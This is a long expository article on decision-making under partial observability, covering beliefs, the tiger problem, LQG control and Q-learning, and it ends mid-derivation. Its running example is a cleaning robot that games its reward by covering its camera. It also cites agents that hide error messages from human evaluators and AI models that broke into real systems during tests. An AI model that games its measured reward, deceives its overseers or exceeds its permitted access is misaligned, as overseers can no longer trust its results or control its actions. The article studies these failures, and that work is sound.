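# Observed Metrics and True Objectives in Decision-Making under Partial Observability

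## What can an agent optimise when it cannot see the state?

Decision-making under partial observability is the study of how an agent, such as a robot, a program or a person, should act when it cannot see the full state of its environment. A maintenance engineer sees the parts a machine makes and has to infer how worn the machine is inside. A doctor treats a disease based on symptoms and test results, without seeing the disease directly. Both have to act on an estimate, and getting a better estimate usually takes time or money.

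The mathematical treatment began in control theory and operations research. Åström described the general framework in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965). *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (1973) worked through a machine-maintenance case and gave an algorithm for finding the best course of action. Researchers in artificial intelligence took up the model in the 1990s and often applied it to robot navigation.

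Most of this work studies how well an agent can act on partial observations. Hidden states also make the agent harder to evaluate. If the agent cannot see whether the machine is sound, the sensor or inspector that grades the agent often cannot see it either, so the grade measures only what the sensor or inspector can detect. An agent that maximises this grade may not be maximising what its designers wanted.

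### From full to partial observation

A Markov decision process, or MDP, models a world without hidden parts. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities and a reward function. A state $s$ is everything about the environment at one moment that matters for its future and for the reward. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the environment moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $T(s' \mid s, a)$, and the agent earns an expected reward $R(s, a)$, a number that measures how well the task is going. "Markov" refers to the assumption that, given the current state and action, earlier states make no difference to what happens next. The agent in an MDP always knows its state. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, say it has "complete and perfect perceptual abilities".

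Rewards arrive at every step, so the model also needs a way to combine them. It usually multiplies a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1, and adds up the results. This total equals the reward the agent would expect to collect if the process had a $1-\gamma$ chance of stopping after each step. Even when nothing is hidden, the way rewards are combined can determine what the agent does. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, illustrates this with a small environment that offers three possible first actions. An agent that counts only the next five steps should take the first, one with a discount factor of 0.9 the second, and one that cares about its long-run average reward the third.

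A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) has all of these components, but the agent cannot see the state. After each action it receives an observation $o$, a signal that depends on the state but may not identify it. The observation probability $O(o \mid s', a)$ is the chance of receiving $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$, and the initial distribution $b_0$ gives the chance of each starting state. The definition has changed little since the 1998 paper, and *Neural Value Iteration* (2025) uses nearly the same components.

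In a very small POMDP, a robot is in charge of one office, which starts out clean or dirty with probability 0.5 each. The robot's camera shows either "mess" or "no mess". It shows "no mess" with probability 0.9 if the office is clean and 0.2 if the office is dirty, perhaps because the mess is behind a desk. The robot can do nothing, clean the office, or cover the camera. Cleaning carries a penalty of 0.2 and always leaves the office clean. Covering the camera carries a penalty of 0.05 and makes the camera always show "no mess", while the office stays as it was.

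Observation probabilities depend on the action as well as the state so that the model can represent the agent covering its camera. Some papers drop the dependence on the action. *Parameter-Independent Strategies for pMDPs via POMDPs* (Arming, Bartocci and colleagues, 2018) makes the observation a fixed function of the state, and *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (2025) uses a noisy channel that depends on the state alone. These versions are equally general, but they need a richer state, which here would have to include whether the lens is covered as well as the mess on the floor.

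The reward in a POMDP depends on the state and the action, as in an MDP, and the classical model does not require the agent to observe it. Baisero and Amato (2021) state in *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* that POMDPs "do not assume observable rewards". They describe a reward as a construct for ranking behaviours by how well they solve a task, and say it is often available while the agent trains but unavailable once it is deployed.

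In reinforcement learning, by contrast, an agent improves by trial and error and normally receives its reward as a number after every step. The agent in *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs*, for instance, receives the reward for the true state along with a noisy observation of that state. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, remark that the learning literature implicitly counts rewards among the observations without making this clear enough.

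The two customs can describe very different problems. Suppose the cleaning robot did nothing and then received a 1 or a 0 according to the true condition of the office. It would know that condition exactly and would no longer need its camera. *Using Rewards for Belief State Updates in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Izadi and Precup, 2005) uses rewards to update the agent's estimate of the state, and reports gains in speed and solution quality on several standard test problems. But in a real office, producing that reward would take a better sensor than the robot's own, or a person to check. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) therefore drops the assumption that the agent always sees its reward.

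### History, belief and policy

The agent has access to its history, the sequence of its past actions and observations. A policy is a rule that maps what the agent knows to an action, or to probabilities of actions. In an MDP the policy can depend on the state, but in a POMDP it cannot. Arming and colleagues express this restriction as a requirement that the policy respond in the same way to any two courses of events that produce the same observations and actions. Choosing actions at random does not help the agent overcome the restriction, since Sinha and Mahajan note that an agent with perfect memory of its history can do just as well by choosing deterministically.

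Histories grow with every step, which makes them awkward to plan with. The classical summary of a history is the belief $b$, the probability distribution over states given that history. When the agent holds belief $b$, takes action $a$ and then receives observation $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s', a)\,\sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid b, a)}$$

The sum is the predicted probability that the action has led to a given state. The factor in front of it weights that prediction by the probability of the signal in that state. The denominator, the overall probability of the signal, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

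Suppose the robot does nothing and the camera shows "no mess". The probability that the office is clean and the camera shows "no mess" is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the probability that the office is dirty and the camera shows "no mess" is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. The belief in "clean" therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82. A "mess" reading would have lowered it to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.40), or about 0.11.

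If the camera errs independently each time, the formula applies again at the next step, with 0.82 as the starting point. A second "no mess" raises the belief to 0.95. If the second reading is "mess", the belief falls to 0.36, still well above the 0.11 that the same reading produces on its own. An agent that responds only to its latest observation cannot tell a "mess" that follows a "no mess" from a "mess" on its own.

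The belief update also depends on the robot's actions. Once the robot has cleaned, the prediction step puts all the probability on "clean". A "mess" reading cannot change this, because it can only be a camera error. If the robot covers the lens instead, the camera reads "no mess" whether or not the floor is clean. The reading therefore cancels out of the formula, and the belief stays at 0.5 because the robot has learnt nothing about the floor.

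An agent can also learn from what it doesn't see. Kaelbling and colleagues (1998) describe an agent in a corridor of four cells, with the goal in the third. The other three cells look identical, and the agent is equally likely to start in any of them. Each time it tries to move east, it has a 90% chance of doing so and otherwise moves west. After two attempts without seeing the goal, its belief that it is in the easternmost cell rises from 0.33 to 0.74.

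The full belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning that it keeps everything the agent needs to choose the best action, as long as the agent computes it from a correct model. Keeping only the most probable state would be simpler, but Kaelbling and colleagues reject this as a general method because an agent that does not track its uncertainty cannot tell when to stop to read a map or ask for directions. The cleaning robot, for example, would record "clean" whether its belief was 0.51 or 0.99.

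### Three objectives under one name

Once the state is out of view, "maximise expected reward" can mean three different things. The classical meaning is the true objective, the expected sum of rewards defined on the real states. For a policy $\pi$ it is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} R(s_t, a_t)\,\gamma^t\right]$$

The expectation averages over the starting state, the transitions, the observations and any random choices by the agent. The agent never sees $s_t$, but $J$ is still a definite number that anyone with a correct model of the environment can calculate.

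The observed objective swaps the reward on the state for one computed from what a sensor reports:

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r_{\text{obs}}(o_{t+1})\right]$$

Any penalties for actions are subtracted from this sum, as they are from $J$. Designers like such a reward because they can read it directly, without a model of the hidden state. $J_{\text{obs}}$ is also mathematically well defined. Averaging $r_{\text{obs}}$ over the sensor's noise gives a reward on states and actions, so an agent that maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$ is solving, perhaps perfectly, a POMDP with the same office and camera but a different reward.

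In the remaining case, the score comes from a judge, which is a person or program that sees part of what happened and estimates the agent's reward. The objective is then the expected value of that estimate. A judge can do better than a raw sensor reading because it can reason about what it doesn't see and mistrust observations that look too good. It can also overestimate or underestimate the reward. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), which analyses AI systems that learn from human feedback, gives an example of each. In the first, an agent hides error messages and the human overestimates its performance. In the second, the human is too sceptical, and the agent avoids being marked down by producing long logs that nobody wants to read.

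### What the robot should do

The cleaning robot example is simple enough to work out by hand. The robot acts only once, so discounting has no effect, and it acts before it has any reading, so its belief is 0.5. Whoever assigns the reward looks at the situation after the action.

A clean office earns a reward of 1. If the agent does nothing, the office is clean half the time, so the expected reward is 0.50. Cleaning guarantees a clean office but carries a penalty of 0.2, so the expected reward is 0.80. Covering the camera carries a penalty of 0.05 and doesn't make the office any cleaner, so the expected reward is 0.45.

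Now suppose the robot instead receives a reward of 1 for a "no mess" reading. If it does nothing, the probability of that reading is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. If it cleans, the camera still falsely reports a mess one time in ten, so cleaning is worth 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70. If it covers the camera, the reading is always "no mess", and covering is worth 0.95.

| Action | Reward 1 for a clean office ($J$) | Reward 1 for a "no mess" reading ($J_{\text{obs}}$) |
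|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Clean | **0.80** | 0.70 |
| Cover the camera | 0.45 | **0.95** |

When a robot maximises its readings, its best action changes from cleaning to covering. It then earns the highest score in the table but does worse on the true objective than a robot that stays switched off.

With these numbers, the reversal requires an action that affects the camera, such as covering the lens. Without that option, cleaning scores higher than idleness in both columns, despite the camera's errors. The errors shrink the apparent benefit of cleaning, which raises the chance of a clean office by 0.50 but the chance of a "no mess" reading by only 0.35. Both increases exceed the 0.2 penalty for cleaning. If the penalty were 0.4, the errors alone would cause the reversal. A robot rewarded for its readings would then leave the office alone, although cleaning would still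 be worth more than idleness.

The robot also loses value because it cannot see the office, but this loss is separate from the loss caused by rewarding the wrong thing, and smaller. *What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?* (2024) notes that taking away an agent's view of the state can never raise the best value it can reach (the paper uses costs, so its inequality runs the other way). A robot that could see the office would leave a clean one alone, worth 1, and clean a dirty one, worth 0.80, for an average of 0.90. A robot that acts blind gets 0.80. If it can take one camera reading first, its best policy is to clean after "mess" and do nothing after "no mess", when its belief of 0.82 that the office is clean slightly beats the 0.80 from cleaning. That policy is worth 0.81. Not seeing the office therefore lowers the robot's value by at most 0.10, whereas rewarding it for the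 wrong thing lowers it by 0.35, the difference between cleaning and covering in the first column.

Replacing the raw reading with a judge does not necessarily fix this. Suppose the judge sees only the final picture, knows the starting odds and the camera's error rates, and assumes the robot did nothing. The judge then credits the robot with 0.82 after "no mess" and 0.11 after "mess". After subtracting the cost of each action, the average score is 0.50 for doing nothing, about 0.55 for cleaning and about 0.77 for covering the camera. Covering the camera still scores highest, even though the judge applies Bayes' rule correctly and is right on average about the idle robot, the only one that fits the assumption.

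### Where the example comes from

The office robot comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a list of research problems about accidents in machine learning that uses the robot as a running example, without the probabilities and costs given here. The passage "Partially Observed Goals" describes the first of six sources of reward hacking, in which an agent scores well in a way that defeats the designer's intent. Amodei and colleagues observed that reinforcement learning agents were mostly assumed at the time to experience their reward directly, even when other parts of the environment were hard to see. Real tasks often require an agent to bring about a condition in the outside world that it can confirm only through imperfect perception. Designers without a perfect measure use a partial one, such as the number of messes the robot sees, and the robot can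 satisfy that measure if it "simply closes its eyes". Capping the reward, one of the remedies the paper discusses, does not prevent this, since covering the lens still scores best in the table, where the reward never exceeds 1.

In the same passage, Amodei and colleagues point out that there is always some reward that depends only on actions and observations and is equivalent to the true objective. They add that such a reward often involves long-term dependencies so complicated that it is "prohibitively hard to use in practice". Rewarding the robot for "no mess" is therefore a bad choice among many possible rewards, some of which would have led it to clean. The passage gives examples but does not explain what separates good choices from bad ones. It leaves open when an agent still maximises $J$ if it acts on an estimate and is scored on what a sensor or judge can see, and which objective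 it pursues when those conditions fail.

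## When does acting on a belief serve the true objective?

If an agent has a correct model of its environment and keeps the full belief, maximising expected reward under that belief is the same as maximising $J$. The agent can discard the rest of its history. This result goes back to Åström in 1965.

### A decision process whose states are beliefs

Suppose the agent has history $h_t$, and therefore belief $b_t$, and takes action $a_t$. It picked the action from the history alone, perhaps with some randomness, so the action reveals nothing more about the hidden state. The expected reward for this step is the reward in each state, weighted by the belief:

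$$\rho(b_t, a_t) = \sum_{s} b_t(s)\, R(s, a_t)$$

Averaging this over all the histories that a policy can produce gives the policy's expected reward at step $t$, because an average of conditional averages is the overall average. Discounting the steps and adding them up gives

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \rho(b_t, a_t)\right]$$

The equality holds for every policy, good or bad, so both sides rank policies in the same order.

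Acting on the belief serves the true objective because $\rho$ is linear in the belief. Suppose the cleaning robot reads its camera once and then does nothing. Its belief in "clean" becomes 0.82 with probability 0.55 and 0.11 with probability 0.45, so its average belief is 0.50, which is the true probability that the office is clean. A reward of 1 when the belief in "clean" is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise, would average 0.55 because it is not linear in the belief.

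The agent also needs to be able to choose well from the belief alone. Given a belief and an action, the probability of the next observation is

$$\Pr(o \mid b, a) = \sum_{s'} O(o \mid s', a) \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

and Bayes' rule turns $b$, $a$ and $o$ into the next belief. Earlier history appears in neither calculation. Beliefs therefore behave like the states of an ordinary MDP with reward $\rho$, and the agent always knows which belief it holds. With finitely many actions and discounted rewards, such an MDP has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, which here is the belief.

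Kaelbling and colleagues concede that $\rho$ may seem strange, since the agent appears to earn reward for merely believing that it is in a good state. They reply that a belief computed from a correct model gives the true probabilities of the states, so $\rho$ is the true expected reward. The agent cannot raise $\rho$ by wishful thinking or by corrupting its own observations. If the robot covers its lens, $\rho$ gives the action its true value of 0.45, whereas scoring it by raw readings gives 0.95.

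The belief process also shows how much information is worth. With a fixed number of steps left, a complete plan specifies a first action and a response to every later observation. Each plan has an expected value in each state, so its value at a belief is a weighted average of those values. With two states, a plan's value plotted against belief is a straight line. The agent can use whichever plan is best at its current belief, so the best achievable value follows the upper edge of all the lines. *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* established that this edge is piecewise linear and convex, so it is made of straight segments and its slope never decreases. Åström had already written a report on convexity, *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete Stateinformation II* (1968).

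For a robot with one action left, the best choice is either to do nothing, which has a value equal to its belief in "clean", or to clean, which has a value of 0.80. The higher of these two values stays at 0.80 until the belief reaches 0.80, then rises with the belief. A camera reading helps only because it can move the belief above 0.80. It raises the robot's expected value from 0.80 to 0.81, so the robot should give up at most 0.01 of value to get it. Because the higher value is a convex function of the belief, a free reading can never lower the robot's expected value.

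### Paying for information: the tiger problem

The camera reading is worth little because cleaning is safe and carries only a small penalty. Information is worth far more in the tiger problem, which Kaelbling and colleagues use to illustrate optimal policies. An agent faces two doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. The tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives a penalty of 100. The agent can also listen, which carries a penalty of 1 and indicates the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the game restarts with the tiger behind a random door.

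If the agent assigns probability $p$ to a door being safe, opening it has an expected reward of $10p - 100(1-p)$, or $110p - 100$. The agent's observations affect $p$ only through the lead, which is the number of times it has heard the tiger on one side minus the number of times on the other.

| Lead | Probability that the other door is safe | Expected reward for opening it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45.0 |
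| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.97 | +6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | +9.4 |

In the discounted game that repeats forever, the optimal policy is to listen until the lead is two and then open the other door. The agent can follow this policy without calculating any probabilities, because the lead determines the belief.

Listening never earns anything directly. The agent must listen about 2.7 times on average to reach a lead of two, so it gains 6.7 − 2.7 = 4.0 per door. If it could also walk away with zero reward, a short-sighted agent that compared only immediate rewards would do so, because every other action has a negative expected reward at the start. An agent that plans ahead listens because the reward $\rho$ at later steps depends on what it will know by then, so it needs no added bonus for gathering information. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that the model contains no distinction between actions that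 change the world and actions that inform the agent, since in general every action does both.

The same calculation determines when the agent should stop listening. A third agreeing sound would raise its confidence from 0.97 to 0.995, but each further listen reduces the reward by 1 and delays the next prize. If the agent could open a door only once and delay did not matter, waiting for a lead of three would be better, with a net gain of about 5.2. The best choice also depends on how many steps remain. With two left, the agent always listens first, however sure it is, because opening a door would reset the game and leave a single step with no information. It then opens a door on the last step if it is confident enough.

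### Missing information and wrong objectives

An agent that could see through the doors would earn 10 at every step. An agent that listens until it has heard the tiger behind one door two more times than behind the other averages about 1.1 per step in the long run. No policy based on hearing can beat that average, although it looks like a bad failure compared with the agent that can see.

Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality*, argue that an oracle with access to the full state is therefore not a fair reference for an agent without it. They split the agent's shortfall into two parts. Their formula uses costs. In terms of rewards, it becomes

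$$J^*_{\text{full}} - J(\pi) = \underbrace{\left(J^*_{\text{hist}} - J(\pi)\right)}_{\text{learning gap}} + \underbrace{\left(J^*_{\text{full}} - J^*_{\text{hist}}\right)}_{\text{information penalty}}$$

Here $J^*_{\text{full}}$ is the highest value a policy can achieve if it sees the state, and $J^*_{\text{hist}}$ is the highest value it can achieve if it sees only the history. Better learning can close the learning gap, but reducing the information penalty requires better sensors.

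Applying the formula requires $J^*_{\text{hist}}$, which is usually unknown. Ouerdane and colleagues get around this by choosing an optimal value function and policy first, then constructing a test problem in which those are optimal. For hidden-state problems they start from an "information state", a summary of the history that determines the probabilities of its own next value and the expected cost of each action. The belief has these properties, and the proof above used only them. The learner sees only observations and rewards, not the information state, but it could still reach the certified optimum from its own history. The resulting problems are somewhat artificial. In the basic construction, the observation is the random disturbance to the information state, which Ouerdane and colleagues acknowledge is not a natural model of a hidden physical process.

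The formula has no separate term for pursuing the wrong objective. For the robot that covers its lens to maximise its readings, the information penalty is the 0.10 lost by acting blind. The 0.35 lost by covering instead of cleaning counts as a learning gap, even though the robot may have learnt to maximise its reward perfectly. More training on the same reward would not help, because covering is already the best action for $J_{\text{obs}}$. A more accurate camera would not help either, because even if it never made a mistake, covering the lens would score 0.95 and cleaning 0.80. An evaluator has to look at both $J$ and $J_{\text{obs}}$ to tell a wrong objective from poor learning. This robot does badly on $J$ while reaching the maximum of $J_{\text{obs}}$, whereas a robot that had learnt badly would usually fall short on both.

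The information penalty can be zero even when the agent is often unsure where it is. *What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?* studies how few observations an agent needs to match the fully observed value. One example is a three-by-three grid with the goal in the bottom right corner. The agent starts in one of the other eight cells at random and would need 2.25 steps on average if it always knew its position. Two sensors are enough to match that average if they are in the two cells above the goal. The agent moves right until a sensor detects it, then moves down. It does not need to know its row, because the best action never depends on it. If the two sensors are instead in the middle and right-hand cells of the top row, the best average rises to 2.75 steps.

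The paper's other running example is a corridor with the goal in the middle. A sensor that reports which side of the goal the agent is on gives it everything it needs. A sensor that reports only the distance to the goal also has two possible readings, but it is less useful because the agent still doesn't know which way to go. The usefulness of the sensors depends on whether they separate situations that call for different actions.

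### When an estimate can stand in for the state

An agent in the tiger problem cannot assume that its best guess is correct. If it heard the tiger once on the left and treated that location as fact, it would open the right-hand door for an expected loss of 6.5, in addition to the penalty of 1 for listening. But treating an estimate as the truth is optimal in an important class of problems.

In a linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem, the state changes linearly, all noise follows a normal distribution, and the cost is quadratic, so that doubling an error quadruples its cost. A simple example is keeping a drifting quantity $x$ close to zero:

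$$x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + w_t, \qquad y_t = x_t + v_t$$

The controller chooses the correction $u_t$ after receiving the measurement $y_t$. The disturbance $w_t$ and the measurement error $v_t$ are independent, and both have variance 1. The penalty at each step is $x_t^2 + u_t^2$, and the objective is to minimize the average penalty per step.

Suppose first that the controller can see $x$. The part of its future cost that depends on the current state then has the form $P x^2$. Choosing the best correction at each step gives $P = 1 + P - P^2/(1+P)$, which simplifies to $P^2 = P + 1$, so $P \approx 1.618$. The best correction is $u = -\frac{P}{1+P}\,x \approx -0.618\,x$. New disturbances keep the average cost at 1.618 per step.

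If $x$ is hidden, the belief is a normal distribution with mean $\hat{x}$ and variance $\Sigma$. The Kalman filter updates both after each measurement. In this example $\Sigma$ settles at 0.618, which equals the control multiplier only because all the constants are 1. The best correction is now $u = -0.618\,\hat{x}$, which applies the same multiplier as before to the estimate instead of the state.

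Stanford's *Linear Quadratic Stochastic Control with Partial State Observation* (2009), a set of lecture slides, proves this for any number of dimensions by working backwards from the last step. The proof relies on the identity

$$\mathbb{E}[x_t^2 \mid h_t] = \hat{x}_t^2 + \Sigma_t$$

Uncertainty adds $\Sigma_t$ to the expected cost, and the controller cannot change that amount. The correction is known, so the filter can account for it exactly, and its size doesn't affect the precision of the estimate. Lecture notes from Polytechnique Montréal also attribute the result to the controller's lack of influence over the quality of the estimate. The controller can therefore choose its correction by solving the fully observed problem with $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$.

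Control theorists call this the separation principle because an engineer can design the filter without knowing the cost function, and the control rule without knowing the noise. The related term "certainty equivalence" means using the estimate as if it were correct. The POMDP agent in Kaelbling and colleagues' paper also has separate parts for updating beliefs and choosing actions, but its policy must account for uncertainty.

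In the Stanford slides, the minimum cost also separates into two parts, the cost of control when the state is visible and the added cost of having to estimate it. In the example, these are 1.618 and 0.618 per step, for a total of 2.236. If the variance of the measurement error rises from 1 to 2, the estimation cost rises to 1.000 and the total to 2.618, while the multiplier in the control rule stays at 0.618. The estimation cost is proportional to the variance of the estimate. It is the information penalty in the sense of Ouerdane and colleagues, who use an LQG problem as their reference case because the penalty can be calculated exactly there.

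The tiger problem lacks both features that make this possible. Its rewards are not quadratic, and the agent determines how good its estimate will be by choosing how long to listen. According to another set of notes from Polytechnique Montréal, a controller outside the LQG case may have to steer temporarily towards a region where its estimator works better, even if that worsens short-term performance. A ship's captain does the same when making a detour to sight a lighthouse.

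### Costs that do not add up

The equality between the two objectives relies on rewards that add up over time. Designers who want an agent to be especially careful about rare, very bad outcomes may have it minimise the expected exponential of its total cost, which gives extra weight to the worst cases. The ordinary belief is then no longer a sufficient statistic.

Two robots each believe their office is dirty with probability 0.5. The first has just started work. The second has been working for a while and has already incurred a cost of 1 if its office is dirty, or 0 if it is clean. The objective uses the exponential of total cost, which equals the exponential of past cost times the exponential of future cost. The second robot should therefore give the dirty case $e^1 \approx 2.7$ times as much weight as the clean one, and plan as if the probability of dirt were 2.7/(2.7 + 1), or 0.73. The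 first robot should plan with 0.5, so the two may need to act differently even though they hold the same belief about the office.

In the linear version of this problem, Duncan and Pasik-Duncan use the solution of what they call an "information filter" as the sufficient statistic and calculate the optimal control from it. A more general remedy is to include the accumulated cost in the hidden state. The agent then needs a joint belief about the office and the accumulated cost, and this belief is sufficient.

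### Beliefs from a wrong model

A wrong model does more damage, because the agent has no reason to notice the error. It still computes a belief $\hat{b}$, but $\sum_s \hat{b}(s) R(s,a)$ is no longer the true expected reward. The agent maximises the value its policy would have if the model were correct.

Suppose the agent in the tiger problem thinks its hearing is 85% accurate when it is 65% accurate. After hearing the tiger on one side two more times than on the other, it opens the opposite door, believing that door is safe with probability 0.97. The true probability is 0.78, so opening the door has an expected reward of −14.7 instead of +6.7. Including the penalty for listening, the agent averages about −3.9 per step while expecting +1.1. Kaelbling and colleagues calculate that an agent with 65% accuracy should wait for a difference of five. That rule also has a negative average reward,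 but only about −0.6 per step.

The model error in that example was large, but even a tiny one can make a system unstable. If a linear-quadratic controller sees the full state, the system is guaranteed to stay stable even when each correction has half or twice the modelled effect. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that no such guarantee exists when the controller relies on a Kalman filter's estimate of the state.

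The proof is a counterexample with two state variables. The filter uses the model to predict the effect of each correction, so if the real effect is stronger, its estimates are wrong, and the controller's response to them makes the problem worse. Doyle's formulas imply that the system becomes unstable when corrections are more than about 6% stronger than modelled, even with the most favourable settings. This tolerance shrinks towards zero as the disturbances grow or as the designer puts more weight on errors in the state. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2010) warn that an LQG controller might work very well at the modelled strength and be unstable at 0.9 or 1.1 times that strength. A policy can therefore be optimal for $J$ under the model and perform very badly in a system that differs only slightly from it. Doyle suggested designing the filter as if the system were noisier than it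 is, which sacrifices some performance under the model but makes the controller more tolerant of modelling errors.

An agent can also treat the model as uncertain. Arming and colleagues do this for decision processes with unknown parameters, such as a fault rate that nobody can measure during operation. They make the parameter part of the hidden state and give the agent a starting probability distribution over its possible values. A tiger agent like this would hold a joint belief about the tiger's position and the accuracy of its own hearing, and it would lower its estimate of that accuracy if the sounds often contradicted each other. The proof then applies to the larger state, but the agent still depends on its starting distribution. If that distribution assigns zero probability to the true value, Bayes' rule keeps that probability at zero whatever the agent observes.

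In 2026, AI models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. They had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them online. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, the models' developer, Anthropic (2026), attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, and retracts its earlier view that the models simply believed their targets were simulated. Estimation error therefore explains the behaviour only in part.

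### The cost of computing a policy

Even with a correct model and rewards that add up, the best policy may be impossible to compute in practice. The tiger problem has only three actions and two observations, but it has 27 two-step plans, five of which are best at some belief, and more than 14 million four-step plans. Good algorithms discard most plans early, but no known method does so efficiently in every case. Notes from Polytechnique Montréal describe such control problems as typically PSPACE-complete, meaning they are among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory.

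If the agent has unlimited time and does not discount future rewards, no algorithm can determine in every case whether some policy reaches a given expected reward. *What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?* uses this to prove that choosing the best sensors within a budget is also undecidable. The choice becomes decidable if the agent may respond only to its current observation, but such an agent cannot use what it observed earlier. In practice, designers settle for approximate plans, and many of their agents keep a cruder summary of the history than the full belief.

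## What is optimised when the agent keeps less than the full belief?

A memoryless policy uses only the latest observation, which is the crudest summary of a history. It needs no model and no record of the past, but it has to respond in the same way to every state that produces the same observation. If two of those states require different actions, the problem is called state aliasing. More training cannot fix it, because both states give the policy the same input.

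### Acting on the latest observation

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, measure the loss from keeping less than the full belief in a world of two states that look identical. The agent has two actions, and a different one is correct in each state. The correct action earns $R$ and moves the agent to the other state, while the wrong action loses $R$ and leaves the agent where it is.

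An agent that could see its state would earn $R$ at every step. A memoryless agent that always takes the same action earns $R$ at most once and then loses $R$ at every later step. With $R = 1$ and a discount factor of 0.9, the first agent's discounted return is 10 and the second's is at best 1 − 9 = −8. The gap grows in proportion to $R$, so there is no limit to how much an agent can lose by confusing just two states. Singh and colleagues conclude that there is no reason to expect ordinary learning methods to degrade gracefully as more of the state is hidden.

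Tossing a fair coin at every step is worth 0, which beats both deterministic policies. Randomness never helps an agent that remembers its whole history, but it helps here because it keeps the agent from getting stuck. Keeping track of odd and even steps helps more. An agent that alternates between the two actions makes at most one mistake, so its policy is worth at least −1 + 9 = 8.

In their 1996 survey, Kaelbling and colleagues describe an agent that leaves an office to find a printer. It often ends up in one of two places that both look like "hall", and it needs to go east from one and west from the other. Any deterministic memoryless policy takes infinitely many steps on average, because it gets stuck in one of the two halls. The best random policy goes east with probability $2-\sqrt{2}$, about 0.59, and west otherwise.

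A simple layout produces the same probabilities. Suppose there is a hall cell on each side of the printer, the agent arrives in the western cell two times out of three, and a move in the wrong direction runs into a wall. If the agent goes east with probability $p$, the expected number of steps to the printer is

$$\frac{2/3}{p} + \frac{1/3}{1-p}$$

The average number of steps is smallest at $p = 2-\sqrt{2}$, where it equals 1.94. An agent that remembered its last move would try east first and then west, and would need 1.33 steps on average.

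The best $p$ depends on how often the agent arrives in each cell. If it arrived equally often in both, it should toss a fair coin. A higher $p$ always shortens the trip from the western cell and lengthens the trip from the eastern one, so no memoryless policy is best in both. This conflict never arises in an MDP, where a single policy is best from every state. Singh and colleagues prove that with aliased states there may be no memoryless policy that is best at every hidden state, or even at every observation. Changing the policy changes both the value of each state and how often each state lies behind a given observation, so a change that raises the value at one observation can lower it at another.

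The designer therefore has to decide how much weight to give each situation. The true objective $J$ weights states by their starting probabilities. Singh and colleagues think this puts too much weight on the start of a task that never ends, and prefer to weight each observation by how often the agent meets it under the policy in question. They show that this amounts to maximising the average reward per step. Once the hidden state has reached its long-run distribution, every step has the same expected reward $\rho$, so the expected discounted total is $\rho/(1-\gamma)$ for any discount factor $\gamma$. They concede that their definition of an optimal policy is "somewhat arbitrary", since the only reason to rule out memory is to save computation.

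Even with the weights fixed, finding the best memoryless policy, whether deterministic or random, is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Jaakkola, Singh and Jordan (1994), in *Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*, offer a tractable method for random policies, but it guarantees only a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. In practice, memoryless policies often do better than these examples suggest. *Learning Policies with External Memory* notes that they perform fairly well in many partially observable tasks, but that basic Q-learning often fails to find the good ones.

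### What Q-learning converges to

Q-learning is a standard way to learn from experience without a model. The agent keeps a table of values $Q(z,a)$, one for each action $a$ in each agent state $z$, where the agent state is whatever summary of the history it keeps. After taking action $a$, receiving reward $r$ and arriving in agent state $z'$, it makes the correction

$$Q(z,a) \leftarrow Q(z,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(z',a') - Q(z,a)\right]$$

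where $\alpha$ is a small step size. In an MDP with $z = s$, the table converges to the true optimal values. The policy that collects the data, known as the behaviour policy $\mu$, makes no difference to the result as long as it keeps trying every action in every state.

With aliased states it does make a difference. The table can settle only where the average correction is zero. The average runs over all the moments at which the agent is in $z$ and takes $a$, and at those moments the hidden state varies. Let $\zeta_\mu(s \mid z)$ be the long-run share of visits to $z$ during which the hidden state is $s$. The action adds no information about $s$, because the behaviour policy chose it from $z$ alone. Setting the average correction to zero gives

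$$Q_\mu(z,a) = \sum_s \zeta_\mu(s \mid z)\, R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{z'} P_\mu(z' \mid z,a)\, \max_{a'} Q_\mu(z',a')$$

$$P_\mu(z' \mid z,a) = \sum_s \zeta_\mu(s \mid z)\, \Pr(z' \mid z,s,a)$$

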